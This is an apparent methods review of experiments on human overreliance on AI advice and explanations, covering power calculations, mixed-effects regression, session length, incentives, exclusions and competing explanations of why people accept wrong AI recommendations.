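Overreliance can only occur when the AI is wrong, so the number of AI errors limits how precisely a study can measure it. Suppose 200 people each judge 20 moles with an AI that is right 95% of the time. They make 4,000 decisions, but only about 200 involve wrong advice. Relative self-reliance is calculated from even fewer decisions, because it only counts those where the AI was wrong and the person's initial answer was right. In the dermatology experiment by Xu and colleagues, each lay participant saw two wrong recommendations. If people can answer 60% of such cases correctly alone, an average of 1.2 decisions per person count towards relative self-reliance.

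### From AI errors to sample size

Suppose researchers expect people to accept 50% of wrong advice in one group and 60% in the other. They want 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting this difference if it exists, and they use a two-sided test at the 5% level. If every decision came from a different person, each group would need this many people:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 385

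The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The second bracket measures how much yes-or-no decisions vary by chance, and 0.1 is the expected difference.

When each person sees several AI errors, the study needs fewer people, but the saving is smaller than one might expect. Someone who accepts one piece of wrong advice is more likely to accept the next, so their decisions partly repeat the same information. If m is the number of AI errors each person sees and ρ is the correlation between one person's decisions, then:

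People per group = 385 × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] ÷ m

The table uses a correlation of 0.2.

| AI errors per person | People per group | Cases per person if the AI is 80% accurate | Cases per person if the AI is 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 385 | 5 | 20 |
| 2 | 231 | 10 | 40 |
| 5 | 139 | 25 | 100 |
| 10 | 108 | 50 | 200 |
| 20 | 93 | 100 | 400 |

Showing each person ten AI errors instead of two cuts the number of people needed by about half but multiplies each person's work by five. However many errors people see, each group needs at least 77 people. The expected difference between groups affects the number of people needed even more. To detect a difference between 50% and 55% with two errors per person, a study needs about 940 people per group.

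For more complicated analyses, researchers can simulate the study by generating many artificial datasets that contain the effect they want to detect, analysing each one as planned and counting how often the result is significant. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) describes a simulation based on a pilot study with 57 people, which led to a planned sample size of 300. The researchers replaced the pilot's effects with target values, which is sensible because small pilots estimate effects poorly. But the main target effects were a rough doubling of the odds that people would change their minds, so the study could have missed smaller effects.

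*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) reports a target of 286 people, based on a standard sample-size calculator and an assumed "medium" effect. The listed inputs don't include the number of AI errors each person sees or the correlation between a person's decisions, so the target is weak evidence of the study's power to detect overreliance.

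A sample size chosen by simulation can also be too small for the comparison that matters most, if the simulation was designed around a different effect. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested models that first detect named features, such as a striped chest, and then use them to classify a case. In two studies with 705 people in total, participants judged ten emails or ten photographs of sparrows, and the AI was wrong on two of the ten. The simulation showed that each of four groups needed 85 people to detect a small interaction between the type of support, the correct answer and the AI's accuracy. By the formula above, groups of that size can reliably detect a change in the acceptance of wrong advice only if it is about 16 percentage points or more. In the email study, people accepted 45% of wrong answers when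 they saw only the AI's label and 32% when they also saw the features (p = 0.047). The sparrow study found no significant difference on wrong answers, but it could easily have missed one large enough to be useful.

### What people learn from extra errors

Researchers can easily include more AI errors by choosing cases on which the AI fails. The comparison stays fair if both groups see the same errors, but participants may learn that the AI is unreliable. The study then measures how explanations affect people who use a poor system.

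*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in 577 American adults. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn $0.50 if it produced the right diagram. Average bids were $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. If the tool had kept failing at the same rate, the chance to use it would have been worth about $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. Bids therefore fell by much less than the tool's apparent value.

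These participants could see which attempts had failed, but people who have to find the errors themselves may learn less. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The first three figures were either all right or all wrong, and this made no detectable difference to how people handled the next seven. Some participants may have overlooked the early errors, and others may have judged each figure afresh.

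It is therefore hard to predict how much adding errors will change people's behaviour. Keeping the system's real error rate avoids this problem, but requires more people or longer sessions.

### Do long sessions cause overreliance?

Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, suspected that long sessions cause some of the overreliance that studies report, because people stop thinking carefully after dozens of similar tasks.

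In a study by Zhang and colleagues, 47 people read 50 short biographies and chose each subject's occupation from five options. They all saw an AI's prediction, and some also saw the words that had influenced it highlighted in colour. Zhang and colleagues divided the tasks into ten blocks of five, and each block had exactly one wrong prediction. They randomised the order of the blocks and of the tasks within them, so harder errors were no more likely to come at the end. For each block, they calculated the share of participants who had accepted the wrong prediction.

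Some participants completed all 50 tasks in one session. Others did one block at a time, with at least an hour between blocks. If fatigue caused overreliance, short sessions should have reduced it.

Overreliance rose by about 1.5 percentage points per block, or 13 points from the first block to the last, while people spent less and less time on each task. It rose in both single-session groups and in the short-session group with explanations, but fell slightly in the short-session group without explanations. Over the whole study, neither explanations nor session length had a significant effect on overreliance per person, but each group had only about 12 people.

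Zhang and colleagues could not establish whether long sessions were the cause. People may instead come to trust an AI more as they use it, which would also happen outside a study. The short sessions may also have been tiring, since participants complained about how many there were. Until a larger study answers this, researchers can at least spread the AI's errors evenly over the session, as Zhang and colleagues did, and check whether the explanation's effect changes over time.

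### A regression model for reliance

A mixed-effects logistic regression can use every decision in a study while allowing for differences between people and between cases. Let p be the probability that a person accepts the advice on a case:

log[p ÷ (1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁E + β₂C + β₃(E × C) + person + case

E is 1 if the person sees explanations and 0 if not. C is 1 if the AI's advice is right and 0 if it is wrong. The last two terms are random effects. "Person" is how readily each participant accepts advice in general, and "case" is how acceptable the AI's advice looks on each case.

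When the advice is wrong, C is 0 and the terms that contain it disappear, so the explanation's effect on overreliance is β₁. Its effect on the acceptance of correct advice is β₁ + β₃, and β₃ is the difference between the two effects.

The formula for the effect on overreliance depends on how researchers code the advice. If they code wrong advice as 1 and right advice as 0, the effect is β₁ + β₃. If they code wrong advice as −½ and right advice as +½, it is β₁ − ½β₃. Anyone who reports β₁ as the effect on overreliance without checking the coding may instead be reporting the effect when the advice is right (under the first coding) or the average of the effects for right and wrong advice (under the second).

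β₃ can be misleading because the model works with odds. In the invented example of 100 yes/no questions, explanations raised acceptance of wrong advice from 55% to 70% and of right advice from 80% to 90%, so the gap between the two rates shrank from 25 percentage points to 20. Ignoring the random effects, β₁ is 0.65 and β₃ is 0.16, and the positive β₃ seems to show that people became better at telling right advice from wrong. It is positive because the explanations multiplied the odds of accepting right advice by 2.25 and those of accepting wrong advice by only 1.91. Researchers should decide in advance which scale answers their question, and report the results as percentages too.

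The model usually needs two more random effects. An explanation may make one AI error easier to notice and another harder, so the model should let the explanation's effect vary between cases. People also differ in how well they recognise wrong advice, so the model should let the effect of C vary between people.

### Why ignoring people or cases overstates certainty

A group of 108 people who each see ten AI errors makes 1,080 decisions about wrong advice. If the correlation between decisions by the same person is 0.2, these contain as much information as about 385 independent decisions. An analysis that treats all 1,080 as independent makes the standard error 40% too small, so a p-value calculated as 0.05 should be about 0.24.

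The study by Zhang and colleagues illustrates the danger. Session length had no significant effect when they compared overreliance per person (p = 0.208), but people with short sessions appeared more overreliant when they fitted a regression to the averages for each block (p < 0.001). The regression treated ten averages from the same dozen people as if they were independent. The two tests don't measure exactly the same difference, but 47 people are hardly enough to justify such certainty about a difference between groups. This problem affects the rise in overreliance across blocks less, because that comparison is between the same people at different stages.

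Variation between cases can matter just as much. In the emissions study by Beck and colleagues, people caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, and only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. A study with only the last kind of error would have found far more overreliance. Everyone judged the same ten tables, and the regression allowed for differences between people but not between tables. The large sample therefore gives precise results for those tables, but much less certainty about others.

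More participants can't make up for too few AI errors. Suppose explanations change overreliance by ten points on average, but the effect varies between errors with a standard deviation of 15 points. If a study uses the same ten errors for everyone, the choice of errors alone adds a standard error of 15 ÷ √10, or 4.7 points. Even with unlimited participants, its power would be only about 56%. With a pool of 60 errors, the added standard error falls to 1.9 points. Each person can still see just a few errors, drawn at random from the pool. Bogani and colleagues drew cases this way, but their pools contained only six wrong predictions for the emails and four for the sparrows.

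### Why interactions need larger samples

A study needs about four times as many people to show that an explanation's effect differs between two procedures, or between experts and novices, as it does to detect a main effect of the same size. Such differences, called interactions, also tend to be smaller than main effects. An interaction half the size of the main effect requires 16 times as many people (*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, blog post, 2023).

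If each person sees two AI errors, 462 people are enough to detect a ten-point effect on overreliance. Researchers would need about 1,850 people to show that the effect is ten points larger in a two-step procedure than in a one-step procedure, and about 7,400 to show a five-point difference.

An effect that is significant in one group but not in another doesn't by itself show that the groups differ. Concluding that they do is a common mistake, which the research methods blog Data Colada calls bad reasoning. For example, an effect of ten points with a p-value of 0.04 is practically the same as one of nine points with a p-value of 0.06.

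The interaction between explanation and advice correctness is easier to estimate, because each person receives both right and wrong advice and their general readiness to accept advice largely cancels out when the two are compared. The number of people needed still depends on the shape of the interaction, and *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* covers 12 shapes. If explanations raise acceptance of right advice by five points and lower acceptance of wrong advice by ten, the two effects differ by 15 points. If they instead raise acceptance of both, by ten points for right advice and five for wrong, the effects differ by only five points, and detecting this difference takes about nine times as many people.

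### Do participants read the explanations?

Sample-size calculations assume that an explanation can affect decisions, but participants may barely look at it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) analysed 283 people who judged student records in two steps, apparently including some participants from their experiment on one-step and two-step procedures. In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the incorrect answer, and 87% of the people shown that explanation did not follow it. In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

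The researchers first assumed that these people weren't taking the task seriously, but found little support for this. Final answers were right 75% of the time when people took less than two seconds and 67% when they took more than 20. The hidden instruction also came with a recommendation that matched everyone's first answer, so participants had little reason to read further. They generally spent about half as long on their final decision when the AI agreed with them.

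A comparison between groups measures the effect of offering an explanation, whether or not people read it. An explanation could therefore help those who read it even if the study finds no effect. If reading it reduces overreliance by 20 points but only a quarter of participants read it, the average effect is five points. Detecting an effect of that size takes about four times as many people as detecting one of ten points. Recording how long people spend on each explanation can help researchers interpret a small or null result.

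Researchers can force people to study explanations by giving them a proxy task, such as predicting the AI's answer. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether results from such tasks carry over to real decisions in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*. The proxy task and the decision task both used photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether the meals' fat content exceeded a certain percentage. The explanation showed either four similar meals or a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised.

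In the proxy task, 183 people predicted the AI's answers. They were right 64% of the time whether the AI explained its answers with similar meals or ingredient lists, but they trusted it more when it showed similar meals. In the real task, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves, most of them with explained advice from the AI. When the AI was wrong, they were right 63% of the time with similar meals and 48% with ingredient lists, a 15-point difference that the proxy task had not revealed. Yet they trusted the AI more when it showed ingredient lists.

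Buçinca and colleagues also report that explanations raised overall accuracy in the real task from 68% to 74% (p = 0.02). This is weaker evidence because only 19 people received advice without explanations, and the reported statistics imply that the test treated 2,016 answers from 84 people as independent. A correlation of 0.05 between answers from the same person would raise the p-value to about 0.12. However, the researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

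They also asked 11 people to think aloud while doing the real task. Most preferred the similar meals, as people had in the proxy task. Asking participants to explain their reasoning may therefore change how they use the AI, so it belongs in a pilot or a separate study.

### Pay, information and feedback

Payment affects what participants try to achieve. A flat fee rewards speed, and participants in a hurry may copy the AI's answers without reading the explanations. The study would then report overreliance that its payment scheme had encouraged. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of people making decisions with AI. Fifty-two mentioned a bonus, but only 12 discussed how payment might have affected the results, and eight did not mention payment at all.

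A bonus doesn't guarantee more careful work. Beck and colleagues offered half their participants an extra £0.75 if they were among the most accurate 10%, and found no consistent effect. The amount may have been too small, most people may have thought they had no chance of winning, or the task may have been too hard.

The bonus should also reward the decisions that the researchers will count as good. If the researchers count a missed melanoma as five times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy but the bonus treats the two errors equally, participants who maximise their pay will appear careless. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) therefore recommends using the same scoring rule for payment and evaluation.

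They also argue that researchers can call people's decisions flawed only if participants had enough information to find the best decision. In their invented example, people decide whether to book flights with help from an AI that predicts delays. People with explanations follow wrong predictions more often, and the researchers conclude that explanations promote overreliance. But nobody told the participants how often flights were delayed, and the AI's confidence figure didn't give the probability that a particular prediction was right, so even a perfectly rational person couldn't have worked out the best choice. Of 39 studies that criticised people's decisions, only ten gave participants in at least one group enough information.

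This objection limits what researchers can say about people's judgement, but a randomised comparison is still valid. If the group with explanations accepted more wrong advice, the explanations caused the increase, even if participants had good reasons to accept the advice.

If people learn the correct answer after every case, they find out how reliable the AI is, so their later decisions are not directly comparable with their earlier ones. People who see explanations may also learn faster, which would mix the effect of the explanations with the effect of learning. This feedback makes sense if users would receive it in practice and the researchers analyse how reliance changes over time. Otherwise, it is simpler to tell everyone the AI's accuracy at the start and give no feedback until the end.

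### Exclusions, preregistration and expertise

Excluding people who fail attention checks can undo random assignment if one group fails more often. In the sparrow study by Bogani and colleagues, 196 of 551 people failed at least one check, and 130 were in the group without AI. The researchers suggest that this group wasn't used to seeing text on the screen and overlooked the instructions hidden there. If those who passed were unusually careful, the 73% accuracy of the group without AI is too high a baseline, and the study underestimates the benefit of AI support.

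The exclusions also left the group so small that the researchers stopped assigning people fully at random after the first 400. The results were the same for those 400 alone, but the uneven exclusions affected them too, so the original problem remains. Placing the checks before random assignment avoids this problem.

The same study shows the risk of excluding people who ignore the explanation. One group could correct the features that the AI had detected, but 35% never did. Excluding them raised the group's accuracy from 83% to 86%, which was significantly higher than the 79% accuracy of people who saw only the AI's label. With everyone included, the difference was not significant. As the researchers acknowledge, people who made corrections may have been more motivated from the start.

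Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, exclusion rules and analysis before collecting the data. It matters because researchers can choose between several definitions of overreliance. If they tried ten independent analyses of an explanation that had no effect, they would have a 40% chance of finding at least one significant result. Preregistration also lets readers see when a prediction fails. Anthis and colleagues predicted that people would bid less after seeing the AI fail on easy tasks than after seeing it fail on hard ones, and reported that the difference was not significant.

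Spillner and colleagues, by contrast, describe their analysis of reading behaviour as exploratory, because they dropped their original questions when they saw how little people had read. When advice contradicted participants' first answer and came with a written explanation, those without AI experience switched 77% of the time if the advice was right and 73% if it was wrong. For those with experience, the figures were 51% and 37%. These figures suggest a good hypothesis for a new study, but the researchers did not test the difference between the groups.

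How far a result applies also depends on participants' knowledge and attitudes. Lay people often can't check the medical reasons an explanation gives, so a study of them may underestimate how well explanations help doctors spot errors. Beck and colleagues found that people who were sceptical of AI caught more of its errors, even though the task had objective answers. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, 94% of participants had at least moderate trust in AI, and a more sceptical group might respond differently.

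Experts are hard to recruit, and giving each one more cases only partly makes up for having few of them. With 14 specialists per group and 20 AI errors each, a study can reliably detect only differences of about 26 points or more. Showing each specialist explanations on a random half of the cases would make the comparison more precise, but the explanations they see on some cases could affect their decisions on others.

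### A specimen protocol

This invented protocol tests whether written reasons change overreliance on an AI that diagnoses moles.

| Element | Plan |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Written reasons change the share of wrong AI diagnoses that medical students accept. The test is two-sided. |
| Participants | 500 students in their clinical years. They must pass two attention checks before random assignment, and the analysis includes everyone assigned. |
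| Groups | Recommendation only (200 people), recommendation with reasons (200), no AI (100). Both AI groups see the same diagnosis, outlined mole and confidence figure. |
| Cases | Each person judges 25 moles with known biopsy results. The AI is right on 20 and wrong on 5, with one error in each block of five. The moles come at random from a pool of 240 right and 60 wrong diagnoses. |
| Explanations | The reasons that the system normally produces, without editing. Before the study, two dermatologists independently rate whether each feature is visible and fits the diagnosis. |
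| Procedure | One step, as in the intended use. Participants know that the AI is right on 80% of cases and that half the moles are melanomas. They receive a fixed fee and an equal bonus for each correct diagnosis, but no feedback until the end. |
| Primary measure | Share of wrong recommendations accepted. |
| Secondary measures | Share of right recommendations accepted, overall accuracy and time per case. The group without AI shows how often students make the AI's mistakes unaided. |
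| Sample size | Detecting 50% against 60% with 80% power takes 139 people per AI group, assuming five errors each and a correlation of 0.2. If the effect varies between moles with a standard deviation of 15 points, it takes 197, rounded up to 200. A pilot with 40 other students checks these assumptions before preregistration. |
| Primary analysis | A mixed-effects logistic regression on the two AI groups, with explanation (E), correct advice (C), their interaction, and random effects for people and moles. The effect of E can vary between moles and that of C between people. With wrong advice coded as 0, the test of β₁ at the 5% level answers the question. |
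| Interpretation | The researchers report the change in percentage points with a 95% confidence interval. If the interval includes zero, they call the result inconclusive unless it rules out changes of ten points or more in either direction. They label all unplanned analyses as exploratory. |

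## Why do some studies find that explanations increase overreliance and others that they reduce it?

The findings conflict partly because studies differ in how they define overreliance, which cases they use, and how many of the explanations reveal the AI's error. Catching a mistake also takes much more work in some studies than in others. Anyone can trace a route through a maze to see whether it runs into a wall, but checking a paragraph on why a health start-up will fail takes longer and may require knowledge the reader doesn't have.

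Researchers have proposed three main reasons why people accept wrong advice that comes with an explanation. People may be saving effort, they may find fluent text persuasive, or they may not know enough to check what they are told.

### When is checking worth the effort?

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) treat overreliance as a choice rather than an unavoidable bias. In their account, a person who gets advice from an AI can do the task alone, check the advice or simply accept it. Accepting takes no effort but risks an error. People weigh the effort, risks and benefits of these options, often unconsciously, so an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking more attractive than accepting.

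In simplified form, a check is worthwhile if:

(1 − a) × d × v > c

Here a is how likely the user thinks the AI is to be right, and d is the chance that a check would expose an error and lead to the right answer. v is how much more a right decision is worth than a wrong one, and c is the time and effort that checking takes.

Suppose a user earns 50 cents for each right answer, thinks the AI is right 80% of the time, and always catches an error when she checks. She can then expect checking to earn her an extra 10 cents per case on average. If checking feels like 15 cents' worth of effort, she accepts the advice unchecked. An explanation that cuts the effort to 5 cents' worth makes checking worthwhile, but if the explanation is as hard to check as the task is to do, she still accepts the advice unchecked.

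Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that many earlier experiments found no benefit because their explanations saved people no effort. For example, reading an AI's explanation of its answer to a reading comprehension question takes about as much effort as reading the passage. Estimating the calories in each ingredient on an AI's list and adding them up is about as hard as estimating the calories in the whole meal from a photo.

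They tested their account in five studies in which people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI.

| People | What varied or was measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 340 | Difficulty of the maze | Explanations made no difference in easy mazes but reduced overreliance in harder ones |
| 340 | Difficulty of the explanation | Easier explanations reduced overreliance more |
| 286 | Difficulty of the explanation | Easier explanations reduced overreliance more |
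| 114 | Payment for a correct answer | Higher payment reduced overreliance |
| 76 | Value of an explanation in money | People valued explanations more in harder mazes and when they were easier to understand |

These samples add up to 1,156, but the paper gives a total of 731, so some studies presumably shared participants.

The maze results can also be interpreted another way. An explanation that makes a route quicker to check can also make a wrong route easier to recognise, so c falls and d rises. People may have caught more errors because the errors became obvious, rather than because they decided that checking was worth the effort. The payment study is better evidence that people make this decision, because money changes neither the maze nor the explanation.

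Payment also mattered when Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, gave 3,132 people difficult knowledge questions that they could decline to answer. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to the AI almost never declined, and they were right about a third as often as people without it. When the researchers rewarded accuracy and penalised errors, people sought and followed the advice less and gave more correct answers.

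This supports the idea that people can rely less on AI when they have a reason to. But a penalty for errors also makes "I don't know" a better option, so some people may have become more cautious without checking anything. The experiments also varied whether people had access to advice, not whether they saw explanations. In the emissions study by Beck and colleagues, a bonus had no consistent effect, although only the most accurate tenth of participants could earn it.

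### Hard to solve or hard to check

A 2024 experiment by Zhang and colleagues seems to contradict the maze studies. Highlighted features reduced overreliance only on easy decisions, while Vasconcelos and colleagues predict the largest benefit on hard ones.

The two results are compatible if "hard" means different things. A larger maze takes more effort to solve, but checking a route still takes no special knowledge. A mole can be hard to diagnose because the dermatologist doesn't know what its features mean, and highlighting them doesn't help her interpret them. The chance that a check exposes an error, d in the formula, is then close to zero. If d is only 10%, the value of a check in the earlier example falls from 10 cents to 1 cent, and even a quick check isn't worthwhile.

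A simpler reading of the 2024 result is that the highlights may have helped by making people look at the case again, whatever was highlighted, because people can usually answer easy questions correctly by themselves.

Both experiments used forms of explanation that predate the spread of LLMs. An LLM can write a fluent justification for nearly any answer, and readers can't check that justification as quickly as they can check a route through a maze.

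### Reasons, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) began by asking 16 people to think aloud while they answered questions with ChatGPT. Participants took contradictions within an explanation as a sign that the answer was unreliable. They also looked for sources to verify the details.

The researchers then ran a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered difficult questions with help from an invented LLM called Theta. They varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it came with clickable sources. Each participant saw all the combinations. The explanations gave reasons for the answer.

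| Added to the answer | Reliance on right answers | Reliance on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Rose | Rose |
| Sources | Rose, but less than with explanations | Fell |

People relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself than when the explanation was consistent or absent, so at least some of them were reading the explanations.

The choice of questions in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* makes the rise in overreliance harder to interpret. People who saw only an answer agreed with it 78.2% of the time when it was wrong and 67.2% when it was right. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly, so the wrong answer was often the more plausible one.

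If 45% of people would have been right on their own, wrong advice without an explanation raised agreement with the wrong answer from 55% to 78.2%, or about 23 points, and right advice without one raised agreement with the right answer from 45% to 67.2%, or about 22 points. Most of the agreement with wrong answers would therefore have occurred anyway. An explanation of a wrong answer often supported what people already believed, so the extra overreliance with explanations may reflect confirmation bias as well as persuasion.

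The results for sources and contradictions also have more than one explanation. A source may have given people the correct answer, or the links may have made them more careful even if they didn't read much. The researchers used contradictions that occurred naturally in LLM responses instead of assigning them at random, and an LLM may contradict itself more on questions where its wrong answer is easier to doubt.

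Kim and colleagues also found that people were more confident and less likely to ask follow-up questions when they saw an explanation, sources or both. This fits the effort account if people felt they had learned enough. It also fits the persuasion account, because convincing text can make a wrong answer seem settled.

### Does more persuasive text persuade more?

If people accept advice because the text is persuasive, a more persuasive version should increase reliance further. Marusich and colleagues preregistered this prediction for their experiment on incomes and student grades. They had eight groups of 40 people, with four groups for each task. Everyone judged 20 cases and learned the correct answer after each one.

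The results did not support the hypothesis. Reliance was significantly higher with neutral explanations than with the AI's prediction alone (p = 0.03), but the increase was not quite significant with moderately persuasive explanations, and reliance tapered off with extremely persuasive ones.

The exaggerated and manipulative language in the extreme versions may have put people off, so the result doesn't rule out that more measured text could persuade them. The feedback may also have weakened the effect by showing people how often the AI was wrong. But the neutral explanations increased reliance without any instruction to persuade, which suggests that people may respond more to an ordinary-sounding justification than to a forceful one.

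People who read the extreme versions also took the longest to decide, even though timing started only after the whole text had appeared, and they were no more accurate. In an exploratory comparison, 30% of people with the prediction alone and 31% with neutral explanations were more accurate than the AI, compared with 23% and 24% in the two persuasive groups. These differences were not significant. People may have taken longer because they tried to check the advice and failed, or because the style distracted them.

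### Screening proposals for a competition

*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024) studied explanations in a real selection process. The 228 evaluators screened 48 of the proposals submitted to a health equity challenge on MIT Solve, a platform that runs competitions for social enterprises. They made 3,002 decisions. GPT-4 recommended whether each proposal should pass or fail.

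Evaluators worked without AI, with only an AI recommendation, or with a recommendation and written reasons. The researchers randomly assigned each evaluator to two of these three conditions. This design makes good use of a limited number of evaluators, but habits from one condition could carry over to the other.

Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that the latest version of the study, from 2026, compares evaluators' decisions with those of an independent expert panel. Recommendations alone improved decision quality, but recommendations with reasons did not, even though people followed them more. The reasons made evaluators especially likely to follow advice to reject a proposal, so they rejected more proposals that the panel would have advanced.

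Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a company blog post about the same version, reports that the panel had four experts. It also reports that people agreed with the AI about 75% of the time with either kind of AI advice, and 54% of the time when working alone. Working alone, then, people would have disagreed with the AI on 46 of every 100 decisions. If the advice never turned anyone against an answer they would have shared with the AI, it changed about 21 of those 46.

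People agreed with the AI about equally often in the two AI groups, which suggests that reasons did little to increase reliance overall. If reasons made people follow more recommendations to reject, either the increase was small or people also followed fewer recommendations to pass. The harm would then come mainly from which recommendations people followed rather than how many.

A rejection counts as false in this study if it disagrees with the panel, and four experts can misjudge an early-stage idea. With only 48 proposals, a few persuasive but wrong rejections could also account for much of the result. GPT-4 had to name the criteria that a proposal failed, so its advice to reject may have contained more specific points than its advice to pass. That difference, rather than a general tendency to give negative information more weight, might explain how people responded.

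### How the conclusions about the proposals changed

The 2024 version focused on how evaluators used the AI's advice. Those with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal than those without it. When the AI gave reasons, evaluators followed its recommendations 12 percentage points more often on subjective criteria, but the reasons had no significant effect on objective ones. Lane and colleagues contrasted this kind of evaluation with tasks that have a correct answer, so they had less basis for calling the extra agreement a mistake.

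*The Future of Decision-Making*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of that version, described advice with reasons as "particularly effective", especially on subjective criteria. The evidence was that people followed it more often, but an explanation that persuades people to accept wrong advice would also meet that standard.

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) were more critical in the next version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. They reported that AI advice improved screening compared with no AI, with or without reasons, but that the reasons added no improvement. They also warned that reasons might lead people to reject unconventional proposals with high potential. In the 2026 version, only recommendations without reasons improved quality.

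The numbers of evaluators and proposals stayed the same, so the change presumably comes from the analysis or the benchmark. All three versions report that reasons increased compliance, at least on some criteria, and the two later ones found that reasons did not improve decisions. It is less clear whether reasons made decisions worse than advice alone did, because finding an improvement with advice alone and none with advice plus reasons doesn't by itself show that the two differ.

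### Experiments with language models as judges

*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) used two LLMs, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, in place of human readers for all 2,730 judgements, including those in the comparison of real and swapped explanations described earlier. Well-written explanations raised the models' confidence without improving their accuracy. This result fits the persuasion account, but it can only suggest hypotheses about human users, not test them.

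The models judged forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. They received the data behind each forecast and each feature's contribution to it, with or without a written explanation. In one task, the explanations appeared only in five worked examples before the test case.

| Task | Correct without explanations | Correct with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
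| Predict how changed data would affect the forecast | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Judge the error after five worked examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a reliable forecast | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognise an unreliable forecast based on falsified data | 30.0% | 15.0% |

None of the differences in the first three rows is significant, but the experiments could have missed useful benefits. When participants predicted the effect of changed data, their odds of answering correctly with an explanation could have been anywhere from 0.79 to 2.37 times their odds without one.

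The evidence on confidence is also mixed. Adding an explanation raised confidence significantly only in the experiment with swapped texts. In the experiment on the size of the error, average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 without an explanation and 3.92 with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.62).

The fall from 30% to 15% is the most worrying result, and the paper interprets it as a loss of ability to detect unreliable forecasts. But explanations also made the models call more of the reliable forecasts reliable. The paper's odds ratios imply that explanations multiplied the odds of a "reliable" answer by about 3.2 for genuine data and 3.1 for falsified data. The models may have distinguished the two as well with explanations as without, and only become more willing to call any forecast reliable.

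A general shift towards "reliable" is still harmful when the data are false, but it calls for a different remedy than a lost ability to tell the forecasts apart. A stricter threshold for approving forecasts could undo the shift but couldn't restore that ability.

### Comparing tasks and users

The table compares experiments in which people gave the final answer. Most of the researchers didn't measure how easily people could check an explanation, so the table's entries for this are judgements based on the task.

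| Experiment | Task and explanation | How could people check it? | Change in response to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | Mazes, with explanations of varying difficulty | By looking at the maze | Accepted less in harder mazes |
| Kim and colleagues | Difficult questions, with LLM reasons | By spotting contradictions or opening sources | Accepted more with reasons, less with sources |
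| Marusich and colleagues | Incomes and grades, with LLM reasons | Only by judging which facts mattered | Apparently accepted more |
| Wright on the MIT Solve study | Proposals, with LLM reasons | By studying the proposal | Accepted more when the AI advised rejection |
| Cohen and colleagues | Logic questions, with LLM reasons | By following the argument | Corrected more |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | Used-car prices, with LLM reasons | By using the listing and knowledge of prices | No clear change |

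People did better where the case contained what they needed to check the AI's answer. But this can't fully account for the mixed findings, because two experiments with questions from the American law school admission test had different results. Explanations made people accept more wrong advice in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, but helped them correct more of the AI's errors in the one by Cohen and colleagues.

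Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that even explanations written by people failed to prevent overreliance in the earlier experiment. Poor machine-written text therefore can't be the only reason the results differ. The studies also used different AI systems, questions and participants. Cohen and colleagues had small groups, so the difference may be partly due to chance.

The effect of expertise is also hard to isolate. In the radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists did better when the AI gave step-by-step reasoning, which they had the training to follow. But the AI's diagnoses were also more accurate in that group, so the experiment can't show that radiologists benefited because they could check the reasoning.

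### Effort, persuasion or missing knowledge?

The three accounts predict different responses when researchers change one feature of an experiment.

| Change | Effort account | Persuasion account | Knowledge account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the explanation quicker to check | Overreliance falls | Little change if it sounds equally convincing | Overreliance falls only if people understand it |
| Pay more for correct answers | Overreliance falls | Little change if people remain convinced | Little change if they still can't check |
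| Make the text more persuasive but no more informative | Little change | Overreliance rises | Little change |
| Teach people how to judge the reasons | Overreliance falls if checking becomes easier | Little change if people still judge by style | Overreliance falls |

The effort account fits the maze studies best. It also fits the study by Warren and colleagues, in which people who received reasons opened fewer of the documents behind the AI's verdict. It fits less well with experiments in which explanations increase overreliance. Accepting an unexplained recommendation already takes almost no effort, so adding a useless explanation should leave overreliance unchanged. But people in the study by Kim and colleagues relied more on wrong answers when the answers came with explanations.

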